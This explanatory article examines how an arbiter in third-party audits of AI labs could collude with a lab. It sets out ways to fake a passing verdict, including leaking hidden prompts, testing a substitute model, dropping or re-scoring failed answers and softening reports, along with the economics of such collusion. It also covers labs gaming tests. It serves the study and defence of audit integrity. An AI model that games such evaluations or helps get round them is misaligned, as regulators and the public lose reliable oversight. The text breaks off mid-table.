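# Collusion between a neutral arbiter and an AI lab in audit protocols

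## Why audits of AI companies bring in a neutral party

An audit of an AI company is an outside examination of one of its models or of its conduct. It may check whether a model can help someone write a computer virus, or whether the company trained the model on unlicensed books. The lab is the company being audited, and the evaluator supplies the test, such as a set of hidden prompts and a method for scoring the answers. Many audit designs add an arbiter, a supposedly neutral party that the lab and the evaluator rely on to handle secrets or give a verdict.

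The arbiter and the lab collude when they have a hidden understanding, paid or tacit, that the arbiter will depart from its duty in the lab's favour. Designers of audit protocols (the steps that the parties agree to follow) commonly assume that the arbiter conspires with no party, and the protocol's guarantee depends on this non-collusion assumption. If the assumption is false, the audit can produce whatever result the lab wants while every other participant follows the rules.

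### Secrets on both sides

Audits use a neutral arbiter because the lab and the evaluator keep secrets from each other, mostly for good reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list these secrets in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The lab's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars by the 2024 estimate they cite, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The lab also guards its architecture, its training methods, the details of its safeguards and its training data. It sometimes keeps the data secret because doing so helps it against copyright claims.

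The evaluator has reason to keep its test secret, because a lab that sees the questions can train its model on them, and a high score would then not show how the model would do on questions it had not seen. Even knowing how the test is scored can be enough for a lab to game it. If a lab learns that only a classifier's true positive rate counts (the share of real cases it catches), it can tune the classifier to flag nearly everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. They add that a lab would not need such sophisticated detection, since it usually knows when somebody is testing its system and controls the system throughout.

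Tests also leak without bad intent. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Balloccu and colleagues of papers on benchmarking (measuring models with standard test sets). In 42% of those papers, the researchers may have passed test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by using an interface whose terms allowed the company to learn from conversations. The data totaled about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

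Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict into set notation. Let $M$ be the model owner (the lab) and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information each of them has. Within its own information each has a private set, $P_M$ or $P_E$, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of required information, $R_M$ or $R_E$, that it may demand from the other, so $R_E$ is part of $I_M$ and $R_M$ is part of $I_E$. A mutual privacy problem exists when

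$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

The evaluator needs information that the lab hides, and the lab needs information that the evaluator hides. If only one of these holds, the problem is simply one of privacy. (The paper's explanation of $P_M \cap R_E$ swaps the two parties, but the symbols are clear and the mutual case is unaffected.) "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, knowledge of what the other party is doing, and assurances, for example that a private set has stayed private.

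The lab wants to know that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and handles the lab's secrets safely. The easy way to make sure is to watch the evaluator at work, but whoever watches also sees the prompts. The evaluator hides these from the lab, which has no real use for them except to cheat.

Some people want evaluators to tell labs more about their methods. After METR (then ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues grant that a lab often knows best how to test its own model, but they would rather give the evaluator more access to the model and accept that it will sometimes rediscover what the lab already knew. That seems right for a test with a pass mark, where help with the test is hard to distinguish from coaching the model, but the case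 for secrecy is weaker for open-ended exploration.

### Whose machine runs the test

Testing an AI model usually requires one party to put confidential material on another party's machine. Rajore and colleagues, who built a platform for running private benchmarks, classify the ordinary arrangements by whose machine is used and whom the other parties must therefore trust.

Evaluators most often test commercial models through the lab's own interface, sending prompts over the internet and receiving answers from the lab's computers. This keeps the model's weights private but exposes the prompts to the lab, so the evaluator has to trust the lab not to train on them. Some labs offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what they send, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or whether anyone could verify that a lab honours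 it. The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the public will get. To limit the damage from leaks, the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark keep a "semi-private" set of puzzles for testing models through a lab's interface. They tested OpenAI's o3 model on that set and held back the fully private one.

The test can instead run on the evaluator's machine, so the prompts stay with the evaluator. This suits models whose weights anyone may download, but a lab with a proprietary model would have to hand over its weights, which is what it least wants to do. Everyone else also has to trust the evaluator to run the test correctly and report what it found.

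The remaining option is to use a third party's machine. The lab and the evaluator both send their secrets there, and the third party runs the test without encryption. The lab relies on it to protect the weights, and the evaluator relies on it to keep the prompts out of the model's training data. This requires no less trust, and if anything more, since one organisation now holds both secrets. The arrangement is attractive because this organisation, unlike the other two, hopefully has no stake in the result. Rajore and colleagues also support two arrangements designed to need no trusted party. One uses sealed hardware, a processor environment that its own operator should be unable to read or alter. The other uses cryptography, which is much slower.

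Bucknall and colleagues give the third party a somewhat wider role. They suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation, checks facts on behalf of each side and tells each what it needs to know. They point out that the usual designs assume only two actors, the lab and the evaluator. An intermediary needs no new technology, but labs would have to give up some control over the process, and they may not want to. In the practice they describe, evaluators work by voluntary agreement, so a lab that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. They say only that someone would have to make sure the intermediary is trustworthy and unbiased, and do not explain how.

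### What the arbiter does

Suppose an evaluator has written 300 prompts and an answer key to test a lab's new model, which must answer at least 270 correctly (90%) to pass. The lab sends the model to a single arbiter, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the key. The arbiter then announces "pass" or "fail" without showing the weights to the evaluator or the prompts to the lab. If the model gets 251 answers right, only the arbiter knows that score.

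The arbiter here has several jobs. It keeps the prompts and the model's weights secret before the test and for as long afterwards as either is worth stealing. It runs the test, which means loading the right version of the model with the right settings and giving it all 300 prompts. Then it scores the answers. Each multiple-choice answer gets a 1 if it matches the key and a 0 if not, and the accuracy is the sum divided by 300. For free-text answers, somebody has to judge whether a half-right reply counts, and near the pass mark a handful of such judgements decides the outcome. The arbiter then reports the result, which may be a bare verdict, a score or a full account. Finally, it settles disputes. If the lab complains that its model failed because of an unfair prompt, the arbiter is the only party that has seen both the prompt and the answer.

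One organisation does not have to do all of this. A court could settle disputes without storing a model, and a data centre could run a test without any say in the scoring. The example uses one arbiter for everything because that design is the simplest and gives a dishonest arbiter the most freedom to act.

Many real audits have no separate arbiter. The auditor runs its own test through the lab's interface and publishes a report. The public cannot inspect the model or the hidden prompts and has to take the auditor's word, so the auditor is also the arbiter and has a duty to be neutral between the lab and everyone who will rely on the report. In one way, this kind of audit is more vulnerable to collusion than the three-party protocol. An evaluator who has given its prompts to an arbiter knows them well and may have tried them on other models, so a strange verdict could make it suspicious, while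 the public has nothing to compare the verdict with.

### A protocol with a named arbiter

LLM dataset inference is a protocol that describes the arbiter's role in some detail. It tests whether a lab trained its large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, on a particular person's work, so it examines the lab's conduct rather than what the model can do. The idea goes back to *Dataset Inference* (2021), a method for showing that someone had stolen a model. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) extended it to models that learn without labelled examples, and assumed an arbitrator, such as law enforcement, with full access to the victim's training data and to all the models. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

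The running example is a writer who suspects that a lab trained on her books. She is the "victim", the lab is the "suspect", and the arbiter is again a trusted third party such as law enforcement. The writer acts as the evaluator by supplying two sets of text for the test. The suspect set holds published passages that she thinks the lab used, and the validation set holds similar passages that the lab cannot have seen, such as rejected drafts of the same chapters. The lab has to let the arbiter see the model's loss on each passage, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Ordinary customers often don't have access to the loss.

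The arbiter first checks that the two sets come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one pile of pages and dealt it into two, and that the writer has kept the validation set private. The arbiter then splits each set into parts A and B.

The arbiter feeds the A parts to the model and computes 52 membership inference scores for each passage, each a rough indicator of whether the model was trained on it. The simplest score is the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. Another compares the loss with that of a second model that cannot have been trained on the text. Maini and colleagues found that most of these scores, used alone, do no better than guessing in fair comparisons. The arbiter therefore combines them with a linear regression. It labels the suspect passages 0 and the validation passages 1, and the regression gives the most weight to the scores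 that best separate the two sets for this particular writer.

The B parts, of up to 1,000 passages, decide the case. The arbiter gives each passage a single weighted score and compares the two averages with a t-test. The null hypothesis is that the lab did not use the books, in which case the suspect average $\mu_{\text{sus}}$ should be no lower than the validation average $\mu_{\text{val}}$. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The arbiter repeats this with ten random splits and combines the results:

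$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i).$$

The combined value is small only if the values for all ten splits are small. If each split has a value of 0.01, the combined value is about 0.096, just under the threshold of 0.1 at which the arbiter finds that the lab trained on the books. A higher value is inconclusive and does not clear the lab. The original 2021 method also had only two possible outcomes, a positive finding and "inconclusive".

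Maini and colleagues tried the procedure on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. It correctly identified the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile and gave no false positives when neither set had been in the training data. They acknowledged that the procedure requires such private, matching text to exist, and that without a legal framework a lab may refuse the queries.

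Since then, the trouble has come mostly from the validation set. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts and trained a model on some of them. They then tested whether the 2024 method would wrongly identify posts the model had never seen as training data. It did so at all five sample sizes they tried, with p-values of 0.002 or less, although a separate classifier could barely tell the two sets of unseen posts apart (it scored 52% to 59%, where 50% is chance). A dishonest claimant could cause this error deliberately by giving the arbiter unrepresentative drafts. Zhao and colleagues propose that the arbiter generate an artificial validation set and correct for the remaining differences between real and artificial text, which would shift power from the claimant to the arbiter.

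Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, object that the artificial text still differs from the real text and takes a lot of resources to make. They instead use random strings that already occur in much online writing, such as shortened web links. Anyone who knows how a service makes its links can produce any number of new ones to compare with those in the suspect set. This should work better for code and forum posts than for novels. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, keep the trusted arbiter but do without the loss values and the matching private text. Their arbiter trains some reference models with the disputed data and others without it, then checks which group the suspect model's answers resemble more. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image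 AutoRegressive Models*, extend dataset inference to a class of image generators, where as few as four samples can be enough.

Researchers also question what a positive result proves. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claimant has to show a low rate of false accusations, and that nobody can measure this rate without knowing the training set or retraining the model. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that a positive membership score may reflect close copies of a text, so it is not valid proof of an individual copyright claim. Research on dataset inference continues, but the 2024 version looks too fragile to decide a case by itself.

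Some newer work tries to audit models without the lab's help. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), the data owner is the auditor and needs only the model's ordinary answers. This testing involves no arbiter, but an owner who wants damages still has to persuade a court, which will probably want a neutral expert to review the results.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

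Proposals for keeping an arbiter honest lean on a few cryptographic tools, all of which fit the example of the 300 prompts.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a hash usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the lab publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who later holds a copy can check that it is the same model.

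A hash hides a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. If the arbiter published the hash of its verdict a week before the announcement, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number before hashing. The party publishes the hash and keeps the secret and the random number private. Later it "opens" the commitment by revealing both, and everyone can redo the calculation. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box because the recipient cannot see inside and the sender cannot change the contents after handing it over.

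In the example, the evaluator would commit to its prompts and key before the lab delivers the model, so it could not switch to harder prompts afterwards. Rajore and colleagues also use commitments to check the quality of a hidden test. The test's owner commits to every item separately, an auditor picks 100 at random, and the owner opens those. If fewer than 95% of the items were sound, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be below $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The drawback is that the auditor has then read 100 items, a third of a 300-prompt test.

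A digital signature shows who issued a statement. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public one. The signer computes a string from the statement and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches that exact statement and key. The arbiter in the example might sign a statement that the model with a certain hash passed the test with a certain commitment. Nobody could then alter the statement unnoticed, and the arbiter could hardly deny having issued it.

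These tools stop each party from later changing what it promised or stated. They do not prove that the arbiter ran the committed prompts on the committed model, or that it counted correctly. An arbiter that saw 251 correct answers can still sign "pass" with a valid signature. Rajore and colleagues describe the same gap for the test's owner, who could show the auditor a good test and then run a bad one, unless a further proof shows that both tests are the same.

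## What a colluding arbiter can do at each step of an audit

Suppose the lab in the running example brings a weaker model that answers 70% of such questions correctly. On the 300 hidden prompts it gets 210 right, 60 short of the pass mark of 270. The lab wants a "pass" and is secretly colluding with the arbiter, which holds the prompts, the answer key and the weights. The arbiter can make up the 60-answer shortfall at almost any point in the audit, but each method leaves different traces. The evaluator can use its knowledge of the prompts to look for them. A later inspector, such as a regulator or a court's expert, may be able to demand the arbiter's records and a copy of the model. The public usually sees only the signed "pass".

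### Leaking the prompts

The arbiter receives the prompts before the test, so it can send some of them to the lab, which trains the model on the right answers. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that the model would pass honestly and $f$ the share that the arbiter leaks. If the model then passes every leaked prompt, those prompts add $f$ to its pass rate and the others add $(1-f)p$, so the apparent rate is

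$$f + (1-f)p = p + f(1-p).$$

A model with an honest pass rate of $p = 0.7$ reaches an apparent rate of 0.9 when the fraction of prompts leaked, $f$, is two thirds. With 300 prompts, it passes all 200 leaked ones and 70 of the other 100, for a total of 270. A model that would pass 251 without a leak needs only 117 leaked prompts to reach the same total. If training is imperfect and the 70% model passes only 95% of the leaked prompts, the lab needs 240 of them.

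These figures assume that the arbiter chooses which prompts to leak without knowing which ones the model fails. If it first runs the test in private and leaks only prompts that the model failed, 60 are enough. The arithmetic is the same when the model passes by refusing dangerous requests, in which case the lab trains it to refuse the leaked requests.

An evaluator that receives only the verdict has no evidence of the leak. If it gets the result for each prompt and has tried the prompts on other models, it may notice that this model does suspiciously well on the hardest ones. The inspector will find that the arbiter's records are genuine, because the model did give 270 right answers. Proof of the leak would have to come from the lab's training data or from messages between the lab and the arbiter.

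### Running the wrong test

The lab can also send a different model from the one it plans to release, perhaps a larger one or a version trained heavily for this kind of test. An honest arbiter would hash the weights it received and compare that hash with the released model's. A colluding arbiter runs the substitute and signs a statement giving the released model's hash. The evaluator sees a normal result, and the inspector finds that a model did produce the answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI audits, argues that even access to a model's internals is not enough for a rigorous audit if nobody has attested what the auditor was given. The inspector can expose the switch by running the original prompts on the released model, which will get about 210 right. The lab may reply that it has updated the model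 since the audit, so the inspector needs a copy from the right date.

A subtler method is to repeat the test and report only the best score. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one model can get different scores on the same prompts. This hardly helps a 70% model, which needs 60 more correct answers than its average to pass. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation of its score is only $\sqrt{300 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 8 answers. But a model with an 88% chance on each prompt, which scores 264 on average, reaches 270 in about one run in six. An arbiter that runs the test ten times will be able to report a pass for it about five times in six. (Real models vary less, since they get many questions right or wrong every time.) The evaluator sees a believable score and the inspector finds a complete log of one run, while the other nine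 runs may show up only in the arbiter's computing bills.

The arbiter can also discard individual prompts as faulty. Some prompts really are ambiguous, so this is not suspicious in itself. If the arbiter discards 67 of the 90 prompts that the model failed, the score becomes 210 out of 233, just over 90%. Anyone who reads a full report can see that 67 prompts are missing, and the evaluator can ask which ones and why. If the report gives only the percentage, readers can't tell that any prompts were discarded.

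Dataset inference, which tests whether a lab trained on a writer's books, is even easier for the arbiter to skew in the lab's favour. The combined p-value is never lower than the highest p-value among the ten random splits, so one split at the threshold of 0.1 is enough to make the result inconclusive.

### Changing the score

If the arbiter waits until the answers are in, it can re-score 60 of the 90 failures as passes. On multiple-choice questions, anyone with the answers and the key can prove this is falsification, but on free-text questions the arbiter can defend each change as a generous reading of a half-right answer, and only the total looks odd. The evaluator will not notice unless it sees the answers.

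An inspector can have someone else mark the stored answers without knowing the original scores. This would be strong evidence if the arbiter kept the answers unchanged, but an arbiter that controls its own log can write 60 better answers into it. *CrossAudit* (2026), a system that records and checks research by AI agents, has a similar limitation. Outsiders should treat its records only as "internally consistent as published" until an outside mechanism, such as a public log, fixes them in place.

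### Softening the report and passing on the methods

The arbiter can leave the score unchanged and soften the wording of the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing leading AI companies, recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. This seems fair to the lab, but it also gives a colluding arbiter an innocent reason to show the lab a draft. The arbiter can then change "The model failed 90 of 300 prompts" to "the model performed well in most areas", which is arguably true. The evaluator and the public see the reassuring wording, and the inspector needs the draft and the lab's comments to see what changed.

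The arbiter can help the lab just as much by delaying its report. If the report comes out three months after the model, the model is sold in the meantime without a verdict, and the public can't distinguish the delay from a slow audit. The arbiter can also hide the result by declaring the test inconclusive for technical reasons. An inspector would then have to establish when the arbiter first knew the score.

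The arbiter can help the lab without leaking any prompts, by telling it how the evaluator writes them and what earns a good mark. This does damage beyond a single audit. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of protocols for swapping digital goods, describes a buyer who checks a text by scanning it for certain keywords. A seller who knows this can string together any text that contains them. Similarly, a lab that knows the evaluator's style can write thousands of practice questions and train its model on them. The model then does well on prompts that never leaked, so the evaluator and the public see a genuine pass, and the inspector finds no false entry in the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for audit criteria to be protected against gaming, which is hard to do if the arbiter is the one leaking them.

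### What a retest would show

Suppose the evaluator writes 300 new prompts of the same kind and has someone other than the arbiter run them. The 70% model should get about 210 right, give or take 16, so chance cannot explain an earlier score of 270. Even 50 new prompts would be enough, because the model would get about 35 right, and a true 90% model scores that low less than once in 10,000 tests.

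Small frauds are harder to catch with new prompts. If the arbiter re-scored 19 answers to raise a model's score from 251 to 270 out of 300, the model would get about 84 of 100 new prompts right. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get about 90, and a gap of six could be due to chance. The new prompts also have to be as hard as the old ones, which the evaluator can check by testing other models on both sets.

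New prompts reveal a false score without explaining it. To find the cause, an inspector can also re-mark the stored answers and run the original prompts again on the released model. For the 70% model that the arbiter passed, the expected numbers of right answers are roughly these:

| What happened | Stored answers, marked again | Original prompts, run again | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter leaked 200 prompts | 270 | 270 | 210 |
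| Arbiter ran a substitute model | 270 | 210 | 210 |
| Arbiter discarded 67 failures | 210 of 233, or of 300 if it kept everything | 210 | 210 |
| Arbiter re-scored 60 failures | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Arbiter passed on the methods | 270 | 270 | up to 270 |

The last row is the worst for the evaluator, which has to devise a different kind of test because new prompts written by the old method don't help. The table assumes that the stored answers are genuine. If the arbiter replaced them after re-scoring, the evidence looks the same as it would for a substitute model. Repeated runs leave only a small gap because they work only for models that nearly pass. A softened or late report leaves no gap if the score in it is correct.

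The lab may refuse a retest, and if it has colluded with the arbiter, it has a strong incentive to say that one audit was enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.

### Other explanations for a false pass

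A retest score of 210 is good evidence that the announced 270 was wrong, but it doesn't prove that anyone colluded. The prompts may have leaked by accident, as when researchers sent test data to OpenAI's models for benchmarking papers. The lab may not know that it trained on them, because labs can find it hard to identify and filter out benchmark data, as Rajore and colleagues note.

Honest scoring mistakes usually look different from collusion. If a careless arbiter marks 10% of all answers wrongly, it fails 21 right answers and passes 9 wrong ones, so the 70% model's score drops from 210 to 198. Random mistakes lower a mostly correct model's score, so 60 errors that all favour the lab need another explanation. That explanation could still be innocent, such as a lenient scoring rule that the arbiter adopted in good faith.

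It could also be a shared blind spot. Arbiters may use an AI model to mark free-text answers, and if that model is closely related to the lab's, both may overlook the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes this with the probability $p_A$ that the audited system misses a fault, the probability $p_B$ that the AI auditor misses it, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two. By the definition of correlation, the chance that both miss it is

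$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

If each misses 10% of faults independently, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, although nobody has done anything dishonest.

An arbiter may also cheat without the lab. It might run 100 prompts and invent the other 200 results to save on computing, or it might sell a copy of the weights. Invented results would help the lab only by luck, and selling the weights would harm it. The lab may also deceive an honest arbiter by secretly sending a substitute model. The retest scores would be the same if the arbiter had known about the substitution, so to tell the two cases apart, an inspector has to find out whether the arbiter checked the hash, what it and the lab wrote to each other, and whether either paid the other. Better checks on incoming models protect an honest arbiter from the lab but don't help if the arbiter is willing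 to skip them.

### Siding with the evaluator

An arbiter can also collude with the evaluator against the lab. If the evaluator works for a competitor or wants a headline, the arbiter can fail a good model. A model with 95% accuracy gets 285 of 300 answers right, and the arbiter has to mark only 16 of those wrong to bring it down to a failing score of 269. The lab would be surprised by the result and the public would see a signed "fail", but re-marking the answers or retesting the model would expose the fraud. In dataset inference, an arbiter that sides with the writer could redraw the random splits until the combined p-value falls below 0.1.

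Theft of the weights is worse for the lab, because a retest can't reveal or undo it. The arbiter can give the evaluator a copy, or let the evaluator's test software take one. Pagnia and colleagues describe the second method for a go-between that runs a checking program written by the buyer. The program sends the seller's item to the buyer, then reports that it is unsatisfactory, so the buyer keeps it without paying. They suggest that the go-between offer a fixed menu of checks, scan the program for forbidden commands, or run it in a sandbox that blocks them. All three defenses rely on the go-between wanting to stop the theft.

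### Secure against the arbiter alone

Cryptographers distinguish an arbiter that cheats by itself from one that conspires. *Fair exchange with a semi-trusted third party* (Franklin and Reiter, 1997) presents protocols that let two parties swap documents through a third. The paper calls the third party "semi-trusted" because it may misbehave on its own but will not conspire with either of the others. Under this assumption, no single party can learn anything useful about the documents by disrupting the exchange.

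A toy scheme shows how a protocol can guarantee that neither the arbiter nor the lab learns anything alone, yet give no protection against collusion. Suppose the evaluator wants nobody to read its prompts before the day of the test. It converts them into a long string of digits, adds a random digit to each, and keeps only the last digit of each sum. The arbiter gets the results, and the lab gets the random digits, which it must hand over on the day. If a digit of the prompts is 7 and the random digit is 5, the arbiter holds 2 and the lab holds 5. It is easy to prove that neither can learn anything about the prompts alone, because the arbiter's 2 could have come from any digit and the lab's 5 was chosen independently of the prompts. But if they share their digits early, they can recover the 7 by subtracting 5 from 2 and adding 10.

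Suppose a protocol hides the number 7 from the lab by adding 5, which the lab knows, and giving the arbiter only the last digit of the sum, 2. If the arbiter tells the lab this digit over the telephone, the lab can subtract 5 and add 10 to recover the 7. The protocol's security proof is still correct, because it only covers the arbiter and the lab each acting alone. The evaluator can't detect the call, since every message it sees follows the protocol. When a designer claims that a protocol is secure against a dishonest arbiter, it is worth checking whether the proof lets the arbiter share what it knows with the lab.

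Pagnia and colleagues say that to be sure a third party won't conspire, the participants would have to know which program it is running. That requires detailed inspection of the code and secured hardware. People usually leave this work to experts, so trusting the third party means trusting those experts.

### Why the parties can't just delete the arbiter

For some audits, a result about fair exchange rules out the lab and the evaluator dealing with each other directly. In a fair exchange, two parties that distrust each other swap two digital items so that either both get what they want or neither gets anything. Pagnia and Gärtner argued in a 1999 technical report that this is impossible without a trusted third party. The later survey by Pagnia and colleagues sketches a proof, which it credits to a 1980 paper by Even and Yacobi.

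Without outside help, no protocol can guarantee a fair swap of the evaluator's prompts for a copy of the lab's weights. Any protocol that completes the swap must end after a finite number of message rounds, so there is some round $n$ in which the evaluator first has enough information to reconstruct the weights. The lab distrusts the evaluator, so it will take part in round $n$ only if it could already reconstruct the prompts after an earlier round $n'$. But then the lab could stop after round $n'$ and leave the evaluator without the weights, so the protocol is not fair. The same argument applies with the roles reversed if the evaluator gets its item first.

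The argument assumes that each item is useful only as a whole and that nobody can take it back. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that there is no solution, even in a synchronous model, where messages arrive within a known time, unless there is an identified participant that all the others can trust in advance. The proof doesn't depend on the link researchers have drawn between fair exchange and consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree when some may fail. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) showed in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* that neither problem is harder than the other for computers that may crash, though many researchers had assumed that fair exchange was. Some tools for detecting crashes solve fair exchange but not consensus, and others do the reverse.

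Some protocols weaken the requirement. In one approach, the parties release two secret keys bit by bit, so that if one side quits, both can find the remaining bits by brute force, but this works only if they have similar computing power. Other protocols reduce the chance of an unfair ending to about $1/n$ with $n$ rounds of messages, so a 1% risk takes about 100 rounds. Pagnia and colleagues consider these impractical because they need special kinds of items or unusual assumptions about the network.

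The more practical approach is to use the arbiter less. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1997) designed a protocol that calls on the third party only when one side cheats or crashes. This saves the arbiter much of its work, but a lab that colludes with the arbiter can still bring it in by provoking a dispute. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, Küpçü and Lysyanskaya stress that the parties still need to trust the arbiter, and they regard reliance on a single trusted entity as one of the biggest obstacles to using such protocols.

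Theorists usually assume that the arbiter won't collude. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes the trusted third party as an agent whose only interest is completing the exchange and who has enough leverage to enforce it. The impossibility result means that the two sides need such an agent, but it gives no reason to think that any real organisation fits the description.

The result applies to audits in which each side must receive something valuable, such as weights in return for prompts, or a confidential test in return for payment. It can also apply to the verdict. The lab and the evaluator could compute the score together by secure multiparty computation, which lets parties compute a joint output without revealing their private inputs to one another. But if the lab learns first that its model failed, it can cut the connection before the evaluator finds out. The simplest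 solution may be to count a broken connection as a fail, though someone would then have to decide which side broke it.

The theorem doesn't cover other audits. If anyone may download the model, the evaluator doesn't need to offer the lab anything for it. In an ordinary test through the lab's interface, the evaluator sends one prompt and gets one answer at a time, so a side that quits early gains little. The lab sees the prompts, but the exchange itself needs no arbiter. The theorem also applies only to exchanges, so it doesn't show that the lab and the evaluator must trust a third party to run the model or score the answers. Those jobs give a colluding arbiter most of its opportunities.

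## Why an arbiter would side with the company it judges

Every method of faking a pass needs a willing arbiter. Economists have studied this willingness since the 1980s, with factories, tax offices and defence contracts in mind. Their standard model has three parties. An agent does a job, a principal pays for it but can't see how well the agent does it, and a supervisor inspects the work and reports to the principal. In an AI audit, the lab is the agent, the arbiter is the supervisor, and the public, or a regulator acting for it, is the principal.

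### Principal, supervisor and agent

The model goes back to the economist Jean Tirole. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) gives the example of a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number. The worker knows how hard he worked, the engineer has an estimate of it, and the owner has only the engineer's report.

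If the owner could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he could get an honest report for a flat salary, because the engineer would gain nothing by lying. He would then pay the worker according to that report. This stops working once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A worker who would lose pay over a bad report will offer part of that pay for a good one, and an engineer on a flat salary earns more by accepting. In Tirole's example, where the owner observes only the delivery and the engineer can always understate the faults, the engineer's report becomes worthless and the owner wouldn't hire him.

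Tirole adds that this outcome is extreme. If the owner later observes something related to the true quality, such as customer complaints, he can make the engineer's pay depend on it. The public could similarly hold back part of an arbiter's fee until people have used the released model for a year. But serious harm from a model may be rare or take longer to appear, so a year without visible harm would not show that the pass was honest.

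### What an honest report costs

In later versions of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. In *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011), the owner of a firm doesn't know how able its manager is. An able manager can pose as a less able one, meet a lower profit target with little effort and keep the benefit, $U$. An auditor finds proof of the manager's ability with probability $p$ and otherwise finds nothing, so an auditor with proof can pretend to have found none.

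The manager will pay up to $U$ for this silence. Secret payments are hard to arrange and lose some of their value in transfer, so a payment of $t$ is worth only $kt$ to the auditor, where $k$ is at most 1. The owner therefore has to offer the auditor a reward of at least $kU$ to get the proof.

Suppose $U$ is 100, $p$ is 80% and $k$ is 0.5. Without an auditor, the owner loses 100 to an able manager. With one, he still loses 100 in the 20% of cases in which the auditor finds nothing, and he pays the auditor a reward of 50 in the others. His average loss is 60, plus the cost of hiring the auditor. If secret payments reach the auditor in full, $k$ is 1 and the reward uses up the whole saving. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme, because the auditor keeps everything it recovers.

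A bounty also gives the auditor a reason to invent problems. Both models rule this out by assumption. In Suzuki's, the evidence can't be falsified, and in Kofman and Lawarrée's, the supervisor can alter a report only with the agent's help. But an AI arbiter can mark right answers wrong as easily as it can mark wrong answers right, so anyone who rewards it extra for a "fail" needs a way to check those verdicts.

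*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers an owner who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both for refusing bribes, even though the honest ones would have refused anyway. The owner can save the money spent on these rewards by tolerating some collusion, but the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent.

### When a false pass pays

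A simplified condition, meant only as an illustration, brings these ideas together. Let $G$ be the lab's gain from a false pass and $q$ the chance that somebody exposes it. Exposure costs the lab a penalty $F$ and the arbiter a penalty $P$. The arbiter would have earned a reward $w$ for reporting the failure. The lab can afford to pay up to $G - qF$, of which a share $k$ reaches the arbiter, so collusion is feasible when

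$$k(G - qF) \geq w + qP.$$

With $q = 0$ and the manager's benefit $U$ in place of $G$, this reduces to Suzuki's comparison of the reward with $kU$. Solving for $q$ shows that collusion stops paying once the chance of exposure exceeds

$$\frac{kG - w}{kF + P}.$$

With $G = 100$, $k = 0.5$, $w = 5$, $F = 100$ and $P = 200$, the threshold is $45/250$, or 18%. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the lab can pay up to 90, which is worth 45 to the arbiter. That exceeds the 25 the arbiter expects to lose, made up of 5 in reward and 20 in expected penalty. If the chance is 25%, the lab can pay only up to 75, which is worth 37.5 to the arbiter, less than the 55 it would need. The table changes one number at a time.

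| Change from the example | Exposure needed to deter collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
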